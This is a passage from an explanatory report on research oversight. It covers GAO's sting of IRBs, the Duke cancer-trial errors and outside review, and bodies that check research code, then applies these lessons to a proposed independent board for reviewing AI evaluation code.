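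GAO then sent a protocol for its device to three real commercial boards. The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. One board unanimously approved the protocol after asking for simpler language in the consent form, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The other two asked detailed questions that GAO's investigators lacked the expertise to answer. In later interviews, a member of one of these boards called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and said the board had voted unanimously to reject it, while an employee of the other called it "junk".

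The approving board accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, though it could have checked this in a public database. The protocol also mentioned animal tests that had never happened. One of the other boards asked for the test results, but the approving board did not.

GAO deliberately chose three boards with light paperwork, so one approval in three is not an estimate of how often boards in general fail. Kutz mentions the false FDA clearance only in connection with the board that approved the device, so the other two may not have had quite the same information. Still, the verdicts differed so widely that a disagreement over details is an unlikely explanation. None of the three boards questioned the fake CV or medical licence, so even the careful ones took some documents on trust.

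ProPublica identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, based in Colorado. Coast said it had relied on its members' credentials, and it promised to reform its reviews. It announced in April 2009 that it would close, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*.

Boards also disagree with each other about honest protocols. In a brief arguing for tighter standards, Arnold Ventures cites research that found inconsistent reviews. Arnold Ventures blames the regulations, which are precise about minutes and membership but leave words such as "reasonable" and "unnecessarily" to the members' judgement. Its position gives it an interest in stressing the problem, but a well-known dispute supports its point about the wording.

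Between 2004 and 2009, researchers at 22 sites gave premature babies a higher or lower level of oxygen, both within medical guidelines. Fewer babies in the lower-oxygen group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but more died. OHRP later found that the consent documents approved by the board at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, did not describe all the "reasonably foreseeable risks". It then suspended its compliance action while it wrote guidance on what that phrase meant. OHRP published a draft in 2014 but had not finished the guidance as of January 2023, according to GAO.

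### Federal oversight and commercial boards

For its 2023 review of the whole system, GAO analysed federal records of boards, drug studies and inspections, and interviewed experts, officials and 11 organisations that run boards. It counted about 2,300 active boards in the United States, 56% of them at universities. Only 2% were independent, meaning they did not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. But these boards reviewed 48% of the drug research in the FDA's data in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. The pandemic slowed research at universities and hospitals, which may explain part of the rise, but the trend began well before then.

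Many independent boards are businesses, and investors have merged them into larger ones. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021. Some of the experts GAO interviewed worried that a board that depends on its clients' fees would be too willing to approve their studies. Others said the larger companies had better-trained staff and more resources.

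Inspection results do not settle the question. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA found its most serious type of violation in 7% of inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of all inspections. But there were only 68 serious cases among boards of every kind, and the rate was highest, at 10%, among boards that belonged to other private organisations, such as research foundations. Inspectors mainly check whether a board follows procedure. In its warning letters, the FDA most often complained about poor minutes and missing written procedures.

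The FDA and OHRP also inspect very differently. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year and reviewed at most three protocols each time. OHRP averaged about seven a year, covering less than 1% of the boards it oversees, but each time it sent 8 to 10 people, who examined 30 to 50 studies and watched one or two board meetings. It found violations in 52% of its routine inspections. That figure includes minor violations and the FDA's 4% does not, so the two figures are a poor basis for judging which boards were worse, though they do suggest that closer inspection finds more problems.

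The FDA and OHRP rarely punished boards. Over the 12 years, the FDA restricted eight boards, for instance by stopping them from approving new studies, and OHRP restricted none. The agencies also relied partly on unreliable data to choose which boards to inspect. One organisation with eight boards reported its total number of protocols for each board, so it appeared to review eight times as many as it did.

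GAO recommended better data, yearly assessments of whether each agency inspects enough boards, and a way to measure how well boards protect people. In its latest updates, from April to June 2024, GAO listed all four recommendations as open, with two partly addressed. The FDA had calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times what it could manage. The FDA also found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it picked for inspection in 2023 and 2024. It told GAO it planned to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

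### Delay without proven benefit

Researchers have long complained that boards delay useful studies and that there is no evidence the delays make anyone safer. Both complaints have some support.

A RAND study of 263 boards in 2017 and 2018, which GAO summarises, found that a full-board review took about 25 days on average at government boards and about 44 days at university boards. Two of the university, hospital or other affiliated boards that GAO interviewed needed about 18 weeks from submission to final approval, while two independent boards needed about three weeks. When a trial had many sites, each site's board traditionally reviewed the same protocol, so one slow board could delay the trial at its site.

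The benefit of review boards is also unproven. GAO found no validated measure of how well they protect participants. Sponsors, investigators and hospitals also try to keep people safe, so the board's own effect is hard to isolate. HHS considered using a national database of adverse events (medical problems that occur during a study) to compare boards, but dropped the idea after commenters objected that the data would come from studies too different to compare.

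But the lack of proof that boards help doesn't show that they don't. When a board succeeds, a dangerous study never begins or begins with a safer plan, so the injuries it prevents don't appear in any record. GAO's fake device is a rare case where this success is visible, because two boards would not approve it as submitted. Reviewing studies too quickly is also risky. The board that approved the device advertised the speed of its reviews, and GAO had reported in 1996 that some boards spent only a minute or two on each study.

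Much of the delay comes from scheduling and duplicate reviews rather than careful thought. University boards often rely on unpaid members with other jobs and meet less often than commercial boards. Since 2020, the Common Rule has removed some of the duplication by requiring most federally funded studies with several US sites to use a single board. The revised rule also exempts more low-risk research. These changes save time without requiring boards to give dangerous studies less thought. It is still uncertain whether the remaining reviews justify the delay, because no one has found a way to measure their effect.

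### What could carry over to evaluation code

The most useful feature is the one-way veto in section 46.112. If an AI company adopted it, managers could still hold back a model the reviewer had cleared, for commercial or other reasons, but they could not release one until the reviewer had accepted the evaluation. The reviewer would not need to run the company or decide which products it sells.

Reviews of AI evaluations could also use the three routes, since correcting a spelling mistake in a report needs less attention than adding a new grader for a test of biological weapons skills. One engineer could approve small changes, and a larger group would decide on any evaluation that bears on a threshold. As in an expedited IRB review, the engineer could ask for revisions, but only the group could refuse approval.

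A company would also have to report changes after approval. If it replaced the harness, tested a different checkpoint or let a model debug the grader, the reviewer would review the evaluation again before the company used the new score. Written minutes would help others check the reviewer's work. GAO learned from the minutes of Coast's meeting that the board had relied on the false FDA clearance.

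Applying the single-board rule to benchmarks that several companies use could save a lot of time, because several reviewers wouldn't have to look for the same broken tasks. One reviewer could check the benchmark's tasks and grader, and each company would then need a review only of its own harness, settings and analysis. But a mistake by that one reviewer would do more harm, because it would affect every company.

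GAO suggested that one way to measure IRBs is to send them mock protocols with known ethical problems and see whether they notice. This would probably work better for code than for ethics, because people can usually agree on whether a planted bug is a fault but may disagree about whether a risk is reasonable. Someone could plant faults in a copy of the evaluation code, such as a test that rejects correct answers or an unintended penalty in the analysis script, and count how many the reviewer finds.

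The pressures that make institutions comply with review boards, however, would not carry over. AI companies pay for most of their own evaluations, so the threat of losing federal research money would have little effect on them. They also do not need a US agency to accept their test results before a release, whereas a drug company needs the FDA to do so. Without a substitute for these pressures, a company could ignore the reviewer's decision or stop asking for one.

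Existing IRBs could not simply take on the review of AI evaluations. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, but most AI evaluations collect information about a model. A study of how well people perform a task with a model's help might qualify, but the rule would not normally apply if the AI company paid for it. The approval criteria also fit badly. People who could be harmed by a model's misuse have not volunteered for a study, so an IRB would have no consent form to examine. An IRB must also disregard long-range effects, which are the main reason for testing a model for dangerous skills.

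The timing would also have to change. An IRB makes its main decision before there are any data. A reviewer of evaluation code could approve the tasks and marking rules in advance, but would have to return after the run to read transcripts and check the analysis. This second review would come shortly before a release, when delay costs the company most. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so an 18-week review of Opus 5.5 would have taken longer than the gap between the two releases.

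An IRB's membership would not suit the job either. Most boards belong to the institution whose research they review, and the one member who must come from outside does not have to attend the vote. A committee set up this way inside an AI company would not be an outside reviewer. The committee would also need engineers who can run the code, because a board that read only METR's description of its method would have missed the unintended penalty in the script.

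## The Duke cancer trials: a review board and faulty analysis code

Between 2007 and 2010, doctors at Duke University enrolled more than 100 cancer patients in three trials that used computer models to help choose their chemotherapy. The models did not work, and Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at MD Anderson Cancer Center, had found errors in the analysis before the first patient enrolled. In 2009, Duke's institutional review board asked two outside statisticians to examine the science. The two reviewers approved it, and Duke restarted the trials.

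### What the models claimed

A chemotherapy drug usually helps some patients and not others. For example, about 70% of patients with ovarian cancer respond to the standard first treatment. In late 2006, Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke claimed in *Nature Medicine* that they could predict who would respond to a drug from the activity of genes in the tumour. Baggerly and Coombes describe the method in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009):

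1. Take a standard panel of 60 cancer cell lines (cells that laboratories keep growing) and pick out the ones most sensitive and most resistant to the drug.
2. Find the genes whose activity differs most between the two groups.
3. Fit a model to those genes and use it to predict whether a patient's tumour will respond.

Duke tested these models in three trials. The enrolment figures come from *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health.

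| Patients | Drugs the models covered | Treatment choice | Enrolled (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lung cancer | Cisplatin | Cisplatin or pemetrexed, each with gemcitabine | 47 (80) |
| Early lung cancer | Pemetrexed and vinorelbine | Which of the two to add to cisplatin | 24 (117) |
| Early breast cancer | Doxorubicin and docetaxel | Chemotherapy before surgery | 56 (270) |

These add up to 127 patients, but *Learning from the Duke Case and the IOM Translational Omics Report* (Baggerly, 2012) gives a total of 117.

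A committee at Duke's cancer centre reviewed the science in the trial plans, but it apparently relied on journals having accepted the papers. The review board considered the risk from the models low because every patient would receive a standard drug. But an oncologist at Vanderbilt pointed out in The Cancer Letter, a cancer research newsletter, that a faulty model can still harm a patient by picking the less suitable of two standard drugs.

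### Rebuilding the analysis

Doctors at MD Anderson wanted to use the method and asked Baggerly and Coombes to check it. The cell-line data were public, and the Duke team had posted its model-fitting software. But the statisticians lacked a reliable record of which cell lines, genes and labels the team had put into the software, so they had to work this out from the published results.

For doxorubicin, the Duke team had posted a table of rescaled gene activity values without the names of the genes or cell lines. Baggerly and Coombes worked out the rescaling, applied it to the public data, and compared the rows by computer until they had matched all 8,958. This told them which cell lines the team had used. One of the lines labeled "sensitive" was NCI/ADR-RES, short for "adriamycin resistant", and Adriamycin is a brand name for doxorubicin. The sensitive and resistant labels were reversed.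 If the method had otherwise worked, a model built on those labels would have recommended the drug to the patients least likely to benefit.

The table of data used to test the model also had errors. It listed 122 patient samples, but only 84 were distinct. One sample appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. The Duke team published a correction with a new list of 95 samples, of which 80 were distinct, and six of those were labeled both sensitive and resistant.

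The published gene list for cisplatin had a different fault. Baggerly and Coombes found that the activity of the listed genes did not separate sensitive cell lines from resistant ones. Every name in earlier lists from the same team had been one row out, so they moved each entry by one row, and the two groups separated clearly. They then tried different sets of cell lines in Duke's software until it reproduced the published figure exactly. The software's output matched 41 of the 45 entries on the shifted list. The paper had cited the other four as biological support for the model, but the chip used in the experiment did not measure two of them.

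The pemetrexed list had the same shift, and its labels were reversed as well. Duke was using a pemetrexed model to choose treatment in the early lung cancer trial. But Duke officials regarded the code used in the trials as separate from the published version, so the reversed labels in the paper do not prove that any patient received the wrong drug.

Some of the mathematics was also wrong. To predict the response to a combination of four drugs, the team added the four probabilities and subtracted their product:

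P(combination) = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ − P₁P₂P₃P₄

If each drug has a 50% chance of working, the formula gives 1.94, but a probability cannot be more than 1. The team's results were all above 1, so the team rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. A later paper, which claimed to validate the approach, used two other formulas. For the best single drug, that paper reported an accuracy of 0.943, while Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

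Correcting the errors did not rescue the method. When the two statisticians followed the three steps properly, their predictions were no better than chance.

*Nature Medicine* published the statisticians' criticisms in November 2007. Potti and Nevins replied that the errors were mostly clerical and did not affect the results, and that the method had since worked on new data. Journals rejected three further letters from the statisticians. The Cancer Letter's *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab* (2015) describes a 2008 memo by Perez, a Duke student who also had doubts. Nevins tried to persuade Perez not to send a letter about the problems, and promised to review the data himself. Before the article appeared, the Institute of Medicine had concluded that nobody used Duke's whistleblowing channels to bring the problems to the university's leaders.

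### The outside review

Baggerly and Coombes learned of the trials in June 2009. In September they published their full analysis and warned that the errors might be putting patients at risk. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research, was already worried. It was reviewing a proposal for another lung cancer trial that would use six of the models, and the proposal's descriptions of them did not match the published papers. The NCI rejected the proposal and contacted Duke. Goldberg, Baggerly and Coombes (2011) conclude from the agency's internal documents that this prompted Duke's review.

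Duke stopped enrolling patients in October 2009. Its review board brought in two statisticians from a list the NCI had suggested and asked them whether the Duke team had adequately addressed the errors that Baggerly and Coombes first reported, and whether the methods were still valid.

The reviewers were supposed to have "unfettered access to all the data, software, and analyses". But Potti helped prepare the data they received, and they met Potti, Nevins and the Duke statistician William Barry in person, according to the *Summary of comments of Dr. Lisa McShane (NCI)* (2011). McShane was the NCI statistician who investigated the models.

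During the review, the Duke team posted new data on the cisplatin and pemetrexed models. Baggerly found that all the validation samples were mislabeled, and sent Duke a report on 9 November. Duke's leaders shared it with Nevins, who asked them to withhold it from the reviewers. They agreed, on the grounds that it might "bias" the review. University officials later admitted this, as Samuel Reich (2011) reported in *Cancer trial errors revealed*.

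So one of the scientists under review made the request, and the university granted it. The Cancer Letter also reports that Nevins had the authority to decide which criticisms and documents the reviewers would see. McShane could not find out who was in charge of the review. She once asked Sally Kornbluth, Duke's vice dean for research, whether the reviewers had checked the predictions for every enrolled patient. Kornbluth was unsure and asked Potti.

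The reviewers reported in December that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", but wrote in the same report that they could not find a description of the methods detailed enough to replicate the findings. According to Baggerly, they had not attempted an exact reproduction. They also agreed with Nevins and Potti that no trial was using the pemetrexed model and that patients were therefore safe, but the early lung cancer trial had been using it since 2007. The trial's title in a public registry included the words "Genomic-Guided Vinorelbine or Pemetrexed", so the reviewers could have found this out without Duke's help.

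Duke restarted the trials in early 2010. Its review board had decided that the trials did not need special permission from the FDA, because the agency had not answered a letter from Potti. The FDA has no record of receiving the letter.

Baggerly and Coombes asked to see the reviewers' report and the data behind it, but Duke told them both were confidential. The Cancer Letter then obtained the report from the NCI through a freedom of information request. Biostatisticians who read it were still concerned, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Raises New Questions About Duke Genomics Research, Cuts Assay From Trial* (2010).

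### How the trials ended

In April 2010, the NCI discovered that one of its grants to Potti was helping to pay for the advanced lung cancer trial, which gave it grounds to demand the data and code for the cisplatin model. The agency could not reproduce the published results. The files Potti supplied did show a strong statistical link between the model's predictions and the response of ovarian cancer cell lines, as the paper had. But when NCI statisticians compared a graph of the supplied data with the published graph, they saw that the data had changed. In June, the agency told the Duke team to find the original records.

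The trials were still running on 16 July, when The Cancer Letter's *Prominent Duke Scientist Claimed Prizes He Didn't Win, Including Rhodes Scholarship* (2010) appeared. Three days later, 31 biostatisticians and bioinformatics experts wrote to the NCI's director with their concerns about the models, and on 23 July Duke suspended the trials again. Years of statistical criticism had not ended the trials, and the discovery of a false claim on the scientist's CV helped to do so. However, the NCI's investigation was well advanced by then and might have ended them anyway.

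Barry eventually found the original measurements for the ovarian cell lines, and they differed from those the NCI had received. With the original values, the link between prediction and response disappeared. The team found similar corruption in other data. In one set of 133 breast cancer patients, 24 of the labels for treatment response were wrong. There were 12 errors in each direction, so the totals were still correct, with 34 patients who responded and 99 who did not, and checking the totals alone would not have revealed the errors.

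Duke ended two of the trials in November 2010. The Institute of Medicine's report gives two end dates for the third, November 2010 and February 2011. By mid-2012, journals had retracted ten papers, and Nevins had said on television that fraud was "abundantly clear", according to Baggerly.

### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

The Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers "lock down" a model before a trial, which means recording every step of the computation and then leaving it unchanged. They should then confirm the model on samples not used to build it. Where feasible, the people running the model should not know the patients' outcomes until it has made its predictions. To change the model during a trial, researchers should amend the trial plan and consult the FDA, and a substantial change may mean starting again.

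The NCI's experience with another Duke model, which predicted which lung cancer patients were likely to relapse after surgery, shows why both steps matter. Before approving a trial of the model, the NCI sent Potti gene data from about 150 patients but withheld their outcomes. The patients predicted to do well had worse survival than the others. Once Potti knew this, the test was no longer blind, but the NCI let him try again. One of his new analyses gave good results. Although the Duke team insisted that the model had not changed, about 70% of the predictions had flipped for patients who were new to Potti, compared with 20–30% for patients from his earlier paper.

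The NCI allowed the trial only on condition that the model did not influence anyone's treatment. When the NCI later obtained the code, it found that two runs on the same data could give different results. The model had never been locked down, but the NCI's condition meant that no patient's treatment depended on it.

The Institute also wanted researchers to release their data and code so that others could check them, and asked funders to consider paying for independent confirmation. Funders have rarely done so because they do not regard it as original science. The Institute suggested that an outside body take over an investigation if the university has too strong an interest in the outcome. It believed that Duke could have prevented the problems by following these recommendations. This is plausible for the models Baggerly and Coombes tested, since a model no better than chance would probably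 have failed a properly blinded test.

### Would full access have been enough?

Kornbluth later said the outcome would have been different if Duke had sent the reviewers to McShane or Baggerly. She is probably right, because the report Duke withheld pointed out the labeling errors, though the reviewers would have needed more than that report.

Reviewers would have needed the original records, because the data that the NCI received with the code in 2010 still contained false measurements. A reviewer who reran the code on those data would have confirmed a false result. Some of the people involved knew that the originals mattered. The Cancer Letter published an email in which Dressman, a researcher who had lost faith in one of the models, wrote about a coming NCI review: "I can just hope they don't ask for original data".

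The reviewers also needed more time and a stricter task. The Institute estimated that a thorough review would have taken four to six weeks of intensive work, and it questioned whether Duke had encouraged the reviewers to be that thorough. They did not have to reproduce a result before approving the science, so they could admit that the methods were unclear and still give a favourable verdict.

Even a correct verdict might not have stopped the trials. Baggerly and Coombes were right about the main errors in 2007 without any special access, but they had no power over Duke. The NCI made more progress because it funded part of the work and could insist on seeing the data.

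A reviewer of AI evaluations could make the same mistake by accepting a spreadsheet of scores, or even a folder of transcripts, that the company's staff had prepared. Copying the transcripts directly from the system where the harness stores them, and letting the reviewer choose which to read, would be safer. The reviewer could also borrow the Institute's two main safeguards by having the company lock down its grader, then running it on attempts whose correct marks the company had never seen.

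## Bodies that review research code, and proposals for more

Duke's outside reviewers approved the science without attempting an exact reproduction. Several journals, agencies and volunteer groups now run the code as a central part of their reviews. Most check whether the code produces the published numbers, but fewer try to check whether it uses the right method, which takes longer and requires someone who knows the subject.

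### Two kinds of reviewer at the US Geological Survey

The US Geological Survey (USGS), a government science agency, reviews its scientific software before releasing it to the public. It calls software scientific if the code contains methods that can affect scientific results, and evaluation code would also fit that description.

Until 2026, USGS required two reviews before approving scientific software, according to its *What types of review are required before approval of scientific software*. The code reviewer is a developer who checks things such as programming standards, security holes and whether the software passes its own tests, and who does not have to know the science. The domain reviewer is a scientist in the field who compares the software's output with outside data or well-known results, and its algorithms with published ones. USGS's *Types of Software Review* adds a security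 check, in which any trusted person can search the files for passwords and personal information.

The software's author chose the reviewers, with the science centre director's agreement, and one person could do both reviews. On the form in USGS's *Software release code review*, reviewers confirm that they have no relationship with the authors that could influence the outcome.

USGS's *SM 502.11 Fundamental Science Practices*, a new policy issued on 1 May 2026, requires at least one review of the software's science, technical quality and security. Several people may share the work. The software can't be published until the centre's director decides that the review was thorough enough and approves the release. Even provisional software needs the director's permission, according to USGS's *Additional Guidance on Review and Approval of Scientific Software*. Any change after release produces a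 new version that needs its own approval, although the director may accept a lighter review.

AI companies could usefully copy the division of labour. An engineer might notice that a tool in the harness is broken, while a virologist might notice that the questions only test textbook microbiology. Both might miss a mistake like METR's unintended penalty, because catching it takes someone who understands both the code and the statistical method. But the appointment rules would be a poor model, since authors had a say in who reviewed them and the head of their own centre makes the final decision.

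### Running the code once

CODECHECK, which Stephen Eglen co-founded in 2019, certifies that someone other than the author has run the code behind a paper. Nüst and Eglen (2021), in *CODECHECK*, describe how a check works:

1. The author submits the paper, code and data, with instructions for running the code.
2. The publisher finds a codechecker, often a volunteer.
3. The codechecker follows the instructions. If something breaks, the author has to fix it, and the codechecker tries again.
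4. When the code works, or the codechecker gives up, the codechecker writes a certificate that describes what they ran and includes a copy of the output.
5. The certificate goes into a public archive, with the code and data unless there is a reason to withhold them.

The first 25 checks generally took two to five hours each, including writing the certificate but not computing time, which sometimes ran to days. A journal can ask for the check before or during peer review, when it can still affect the decision to publish. It can also ask after accepting the paper, but then the check mostly serves to give the author a badge.

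A codechecker confirms that the code generates the output the author claims, but does not judge whether it is the right code for the research question. In practice, the check may be lighter. *CODECHECK*, a set of slides by Eglen and Nüst (2026), says that codecheckers make sure the code produces the expected number of output files, but do not check what the files contain. They publish the files so that others can check the contents. Dutch technical universities now offer the service to their researchers, and 4TU.ResearchData's *CODECHECK* warns that the resulting "Code Works" badge does not cover scientific correctness or code quality.

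As of April 2026, Eglen had never had a reproduction fail, but authors can keep repairing their code until it runs, and those who volunteer for a check probably have better code than average. According to the slides, it is also "very easy to cheat the system". An AI company would have more reason to cheat than a researcher, because it could gain an earlier release, while a researcher would gain little more than a badge.

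The best-known check was of CovidSim, the epidemic model behind a report that Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. The report suggested that up to half a million people in the UK could die if the government took no measures, and many people cite it as a main reason for the lockdown that followed. Imperial did not release the code immediately. Eglen later reran the simulations on a high-performance computer at Cambridge with help from Kacper Kornet, according to DAMTP, Eglen's department.

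He used a reworked version of the code. According to the University of Cambridge, his output was identical to what Neil Ferguson, the head of the Imperial team, had obtained with that version, and it mostly differed by less than 5% from the figures in the March report. CODECHECK (2020) published the certificate on 29 May. This check involved much more than counting files, so a reader has to read a certificate to know how much it covers.

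Eglen did not review the epidemiology. *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9* also reproduced the March predictions, then found that CovidSim would have forecast the epidemic well if the team had assumed a higher initial R0 (the average number of people each infected person infects). An AI evaluation's results could likewise be reproduced and still underestimate the model's capabilities because of poor elicitation.

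### Journals that can refuse to publish

Economics journals have more power over authors. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* (February 2026) requires authors to provide their data and code before the association's journals accept a paper. The association's data editor then checks whether the code reproduces the results. If it doesn't, the authors get a report on what to fix and have to resubmit.

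Lars Vilhuber, the first data editor, took the post in 2018 and runs the checks from a laboratory at Cornell University that handles about 400 articles a year. According to the AEA Data Editor, the laboratory has received about 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, or 1.6 per manuscript. Most papers need no more than two rounds. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training, which shows that much of the work needs patience rather than expertise. With so little training, they can report that a table doesn't match, but will seldom know whether the authors chose the right statistical model.

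Economists who use data they cannot publish, such as tax records, must still publish their code, preserve the data for at least five years and explain how others can apply for access. The association generally does not accept an offer to supply data on request if the authors would decide who gets it. Authors can also say whether they can give a private copy of the data to the data editor or an outside checker.

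One such outside checker is cascad, a French nonprofit that Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded in 2019. Pérignon explains in *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* that its staff recreate the author's computing environment, run all the code, and compare every number in the tables and every curve in the figures with the originals. They send a report to the journal's data editor, who decides whether the paper passes or needs another round. By 2024, cascad had done about 80 checks for the American Economic Association and Britain's Royal Economic Society.

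Researchers can also ask for a certificate before they submit a paper. They provide the draft, the code, the data or directions for obtaining it, and a file listing the required software versions, memory and running time. cascad's *Guidelines for Authors* (2019) let them choose whether to publish the code and data.

Reviewers can check research that uses confidential data. Since 2020, cascad has worked with CASD, a French centre that gives approved researchers secure access to official records on people and companies. Under the scheme described in CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, a checker tests the author's code on the confidential data. Pérignon cites a count of 134 articles in 91 journals that used the centre's data. Without this arrangement, each journal would have had to go through a lengthy accreditation process. AI companies often give confidentiality as a reason to withhold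 evaluation code, but the French scheme shows that a reviewer can check results without making the underlying material public. The comparison is limited because an AI company would control access to its own data, whereas CASD controls access to the French data.

Research code often fails to reproduce the original results when someone else first runs it. In 2021, cascad tested the work of 168 research teams that had all answered the same six questions using the same 720 million financial transactions. Running a team's code on the same data gave exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Other studies in economics and finance found success rates as low as 14%. Missing files and bugs were the main causes of failure.

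Pérignon also cites an estimate he helped produce, that a check would cost $763 per paper on average if 12 leading economics journals each had their own checking team, and $330 if they shared one. He runs a body that would benefit from centralisation, but it is plausible that sharing equipment and software would save the journals money.

Compulsory checks seem to make research more reproducible. *Scaling Reproducibility* used an AI-assisted system to rerun a sample of 384 studies from the three top political science journals. It reports that the share of papers that reproduced in full rose from 29.6% to 79.8% after the journals adopted rules on sharing data and checking results. Software and habits also improved over those years, so the rules may not explain the whole increase. Among papers whose files were accessible, 94.4% reproduced in full, so the main obstacle was getting the files.

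### Conferences, spacecraft and paid reviewers

Many computer science conferences have an artifact evaluation committee, which reviews the code or data (the "artifact") that accompanies a paper. The committee, often made up of doctoral students and other junior researchers, typically starts after the conference has accepted the paper. Members try to run the code and award badges for, say, software that works or results they could reproduce. Failing usually means only that the paper doesn't get a badge. This makes it easier for authors to take part, but gives the committee little influence over a paper with a serious error.

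NASA's Independent Verification and Validation programme starts much earlier. Its engineers examine the requirements, design, code and tests for important missions while a separate team is still building the software, and they report the problems they find. An AI company could find a broken grader this way months before a release, when it would be easy to fix. However, the reviewers would have to follow the project for longer and might grow close to the people whose work they check.

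ERROR, a programme based at the University of Bern, pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers and pays them more for finding serious ones. It is modelled on the bounties that software companies pay for security bugs. Authors have to agree to the review and are paid for taking part. Unlike a flat fee, the bonus gives reviewers a reason to keep looking after the code has run successfully. But authors who suspect a serious mistake can decline, so a voluntary scheme may miss the papers that most need checking.

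### The case against compulsory code review

In 2013, programmers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed extracts of about 200 lines of code from six papers in computational biology. Roger Peng, a biostatistician, worried that such reviews would discourage scientists from publishing their code. Broman largely agreed in *Code review*, where he feared that harsh reviews would make authors less willing to share. He would have liked a second programmer to study every piece of scientific code, but he doubted that journals had the resources and did not want rigorous review to be compulsory before publication.

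Peng had also said that scientists should release more code, "not improve how it looks". Titus Brown, a biologist who supported the reviews, replied that Peng had misunderstood code review. Broman accepted that code review is about more than appearance, but this does not address the worry about discouraging people.

The blog Simply Statistics (2013) gave an example of what Peng feared. Its writers had published their code with a paper, and a critic found a bug that scrambled the journal names in two figures. The writers said the bug did not change the conclusions, but the critic used it to mock the whole analysis. The blog recommended "code evaluation and update", in which reviewers help repair the code as well as criticise it.

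Boettiger was more concerned with the practical problems of who would organise the reviews, reward the reviewers and pay for the system. He would sooner trust software with a long history and many users than software that had only passed peer review. He later softened his view and called education and peer review the best way forward, though a slow one. Judging software by its history and users would not help much with a company's private evaluation code, which has no outside users to report bugs.

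A research unit in Zurich has required code review since early 2019. Before researchers there can open the held-out data for testing a machine learning model, or submit a paper, an independent colleague must review their code. The reviewer reproduces the results on another machine, goes through the analysis and looks for common mistakes. *Structured Code Review in Translational Neuromodeling and Computational Psychiatry* (2025) describes several significant errors found this way. In one kind, rows of data had shifted so that people were matched with someone else's results, much like the shifted gene lists at Duke. Another error, an unintended default setting, was found only after publication. The paper concludes that the benefits "vastly outweigh" the costs. All its authors have worked at the unit, so they know the system well but are not neutral judges of it.

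How convincing the cost objection is depends on what the reviewer has to do. Ivimey-Cook, Pick and colleagues, in *Implementing Code Review in the Scientific Workflow*, divide the work into four questions:

- Does the code match the method the authors reported?
- Does it run?
- Is it reliable, meaning that it gives correct results at each step?
- Does it reproduce the published results?

Running the code and comparing the output is affordable. At Pérignon's prices, 400 papers a year would cost between about $130,000 and $305,000. Reliability is much harder to check. Ivimey-Cook and colleagues say that errors such as picking the wrong column from a table are extremely difficult to find without knowing the data and code well. Broman was probably right that journals could not pay for such a check on every paper. But an AI company has far fewer evaluations that bear on a threshold than a large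 publisher has papers, and it can afford to have them reviewed.

Discouragement is a more serious worry for AI. An economist who wants to publish in a leading journal has to hand over the code, but a company that finds review unpleasant could run fewer evaluations or stop publishing the results. Reviewers should therefore report how much each bug changes the score, so that critics cannot easily present a harmless bug as a scandal. Requiring sound evidence for each threshold would also help, because a company could not then avoid review by dropping a test.

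### Proposals for AI

Some people in AI safety want an organisation that would replicate the field's most important papers. The idea came from a researcher who had struggled to replicate several well-received papers and thought one of them was mostly false and had good statistics only because of an unusual evaluation set-up. The researcher did not name the paper, so others cannot check the claim. The original estimate was that a junior researcher could judge a paper in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could cover most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. Larger replications would be more expensive because computing alone can cost thousands of dollars.

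The team would write new code from each paper's description, contact the authors if the results differed, and publish their comments alongside its report. Sceptics replied that important results attract scrutiny anyway, and that AI companies already test the methods they want to use. However, companies may keep those tests private, and by the time a result is famous, other researchers may have built on a mistake. The supporters' main public example was an old paper whose authors had already admitted that parts of it were misleading, so it is hard to say how many errors the new organisation would find that others would miss.

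This plan would help less with a release decision. New code can show that a finding holds up, but if its score differs from the company's, the mistake could be in either version of the code.

Another proposal, from someone who worked on OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, is for outsiders to run the evaluations that companies report at release. A company would give an independent organisation access to a checkpoint at least a week before release and choose which evaluations the organisation should run. The organisation would use the same method for every company and commit to publishing the results at launch. If a company preferred its own harness, the organisation would report the score from that harness next to the standard one. Different nonprofits could specialise in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. Companies, governments and donors would fund them, but no single funder would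 be indispensable and no company would have a seat on their boards.

This proposal would solve most of the reporting problems with SWE-bench Verified. Readers could also compare the two scores to see how much the harness mattered, as they could for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But a company that picks the evaluations can leave out the ones on which its model looks dangerous, and it could submit a checkpoint that differs from the one it releases. The proposal acknowledges that it is difficult to confirm that the two checkpoints match.

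If an outsider did the work instead, someone would still have to review the outsider's code, because outside evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI have also made mistakes.

### A board for evaluation code

A board modelled on an institutional review board could fill these gaps. None of the organisations or proposals above includes every part of the design below, although most parts have a precedent.

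| Part | Design | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A company wants to use a result to show that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are good enough | IRBs and USGS require review before an activity or release; no body above ties review to a danger threshold |
| Members | At least two engineers, a statistician, a specialist in the danger being tested and a member of the public, none of them chosen by the company | USGS uses code and domain reviewers; IRBs have a non-scientist; the full mix is untried |
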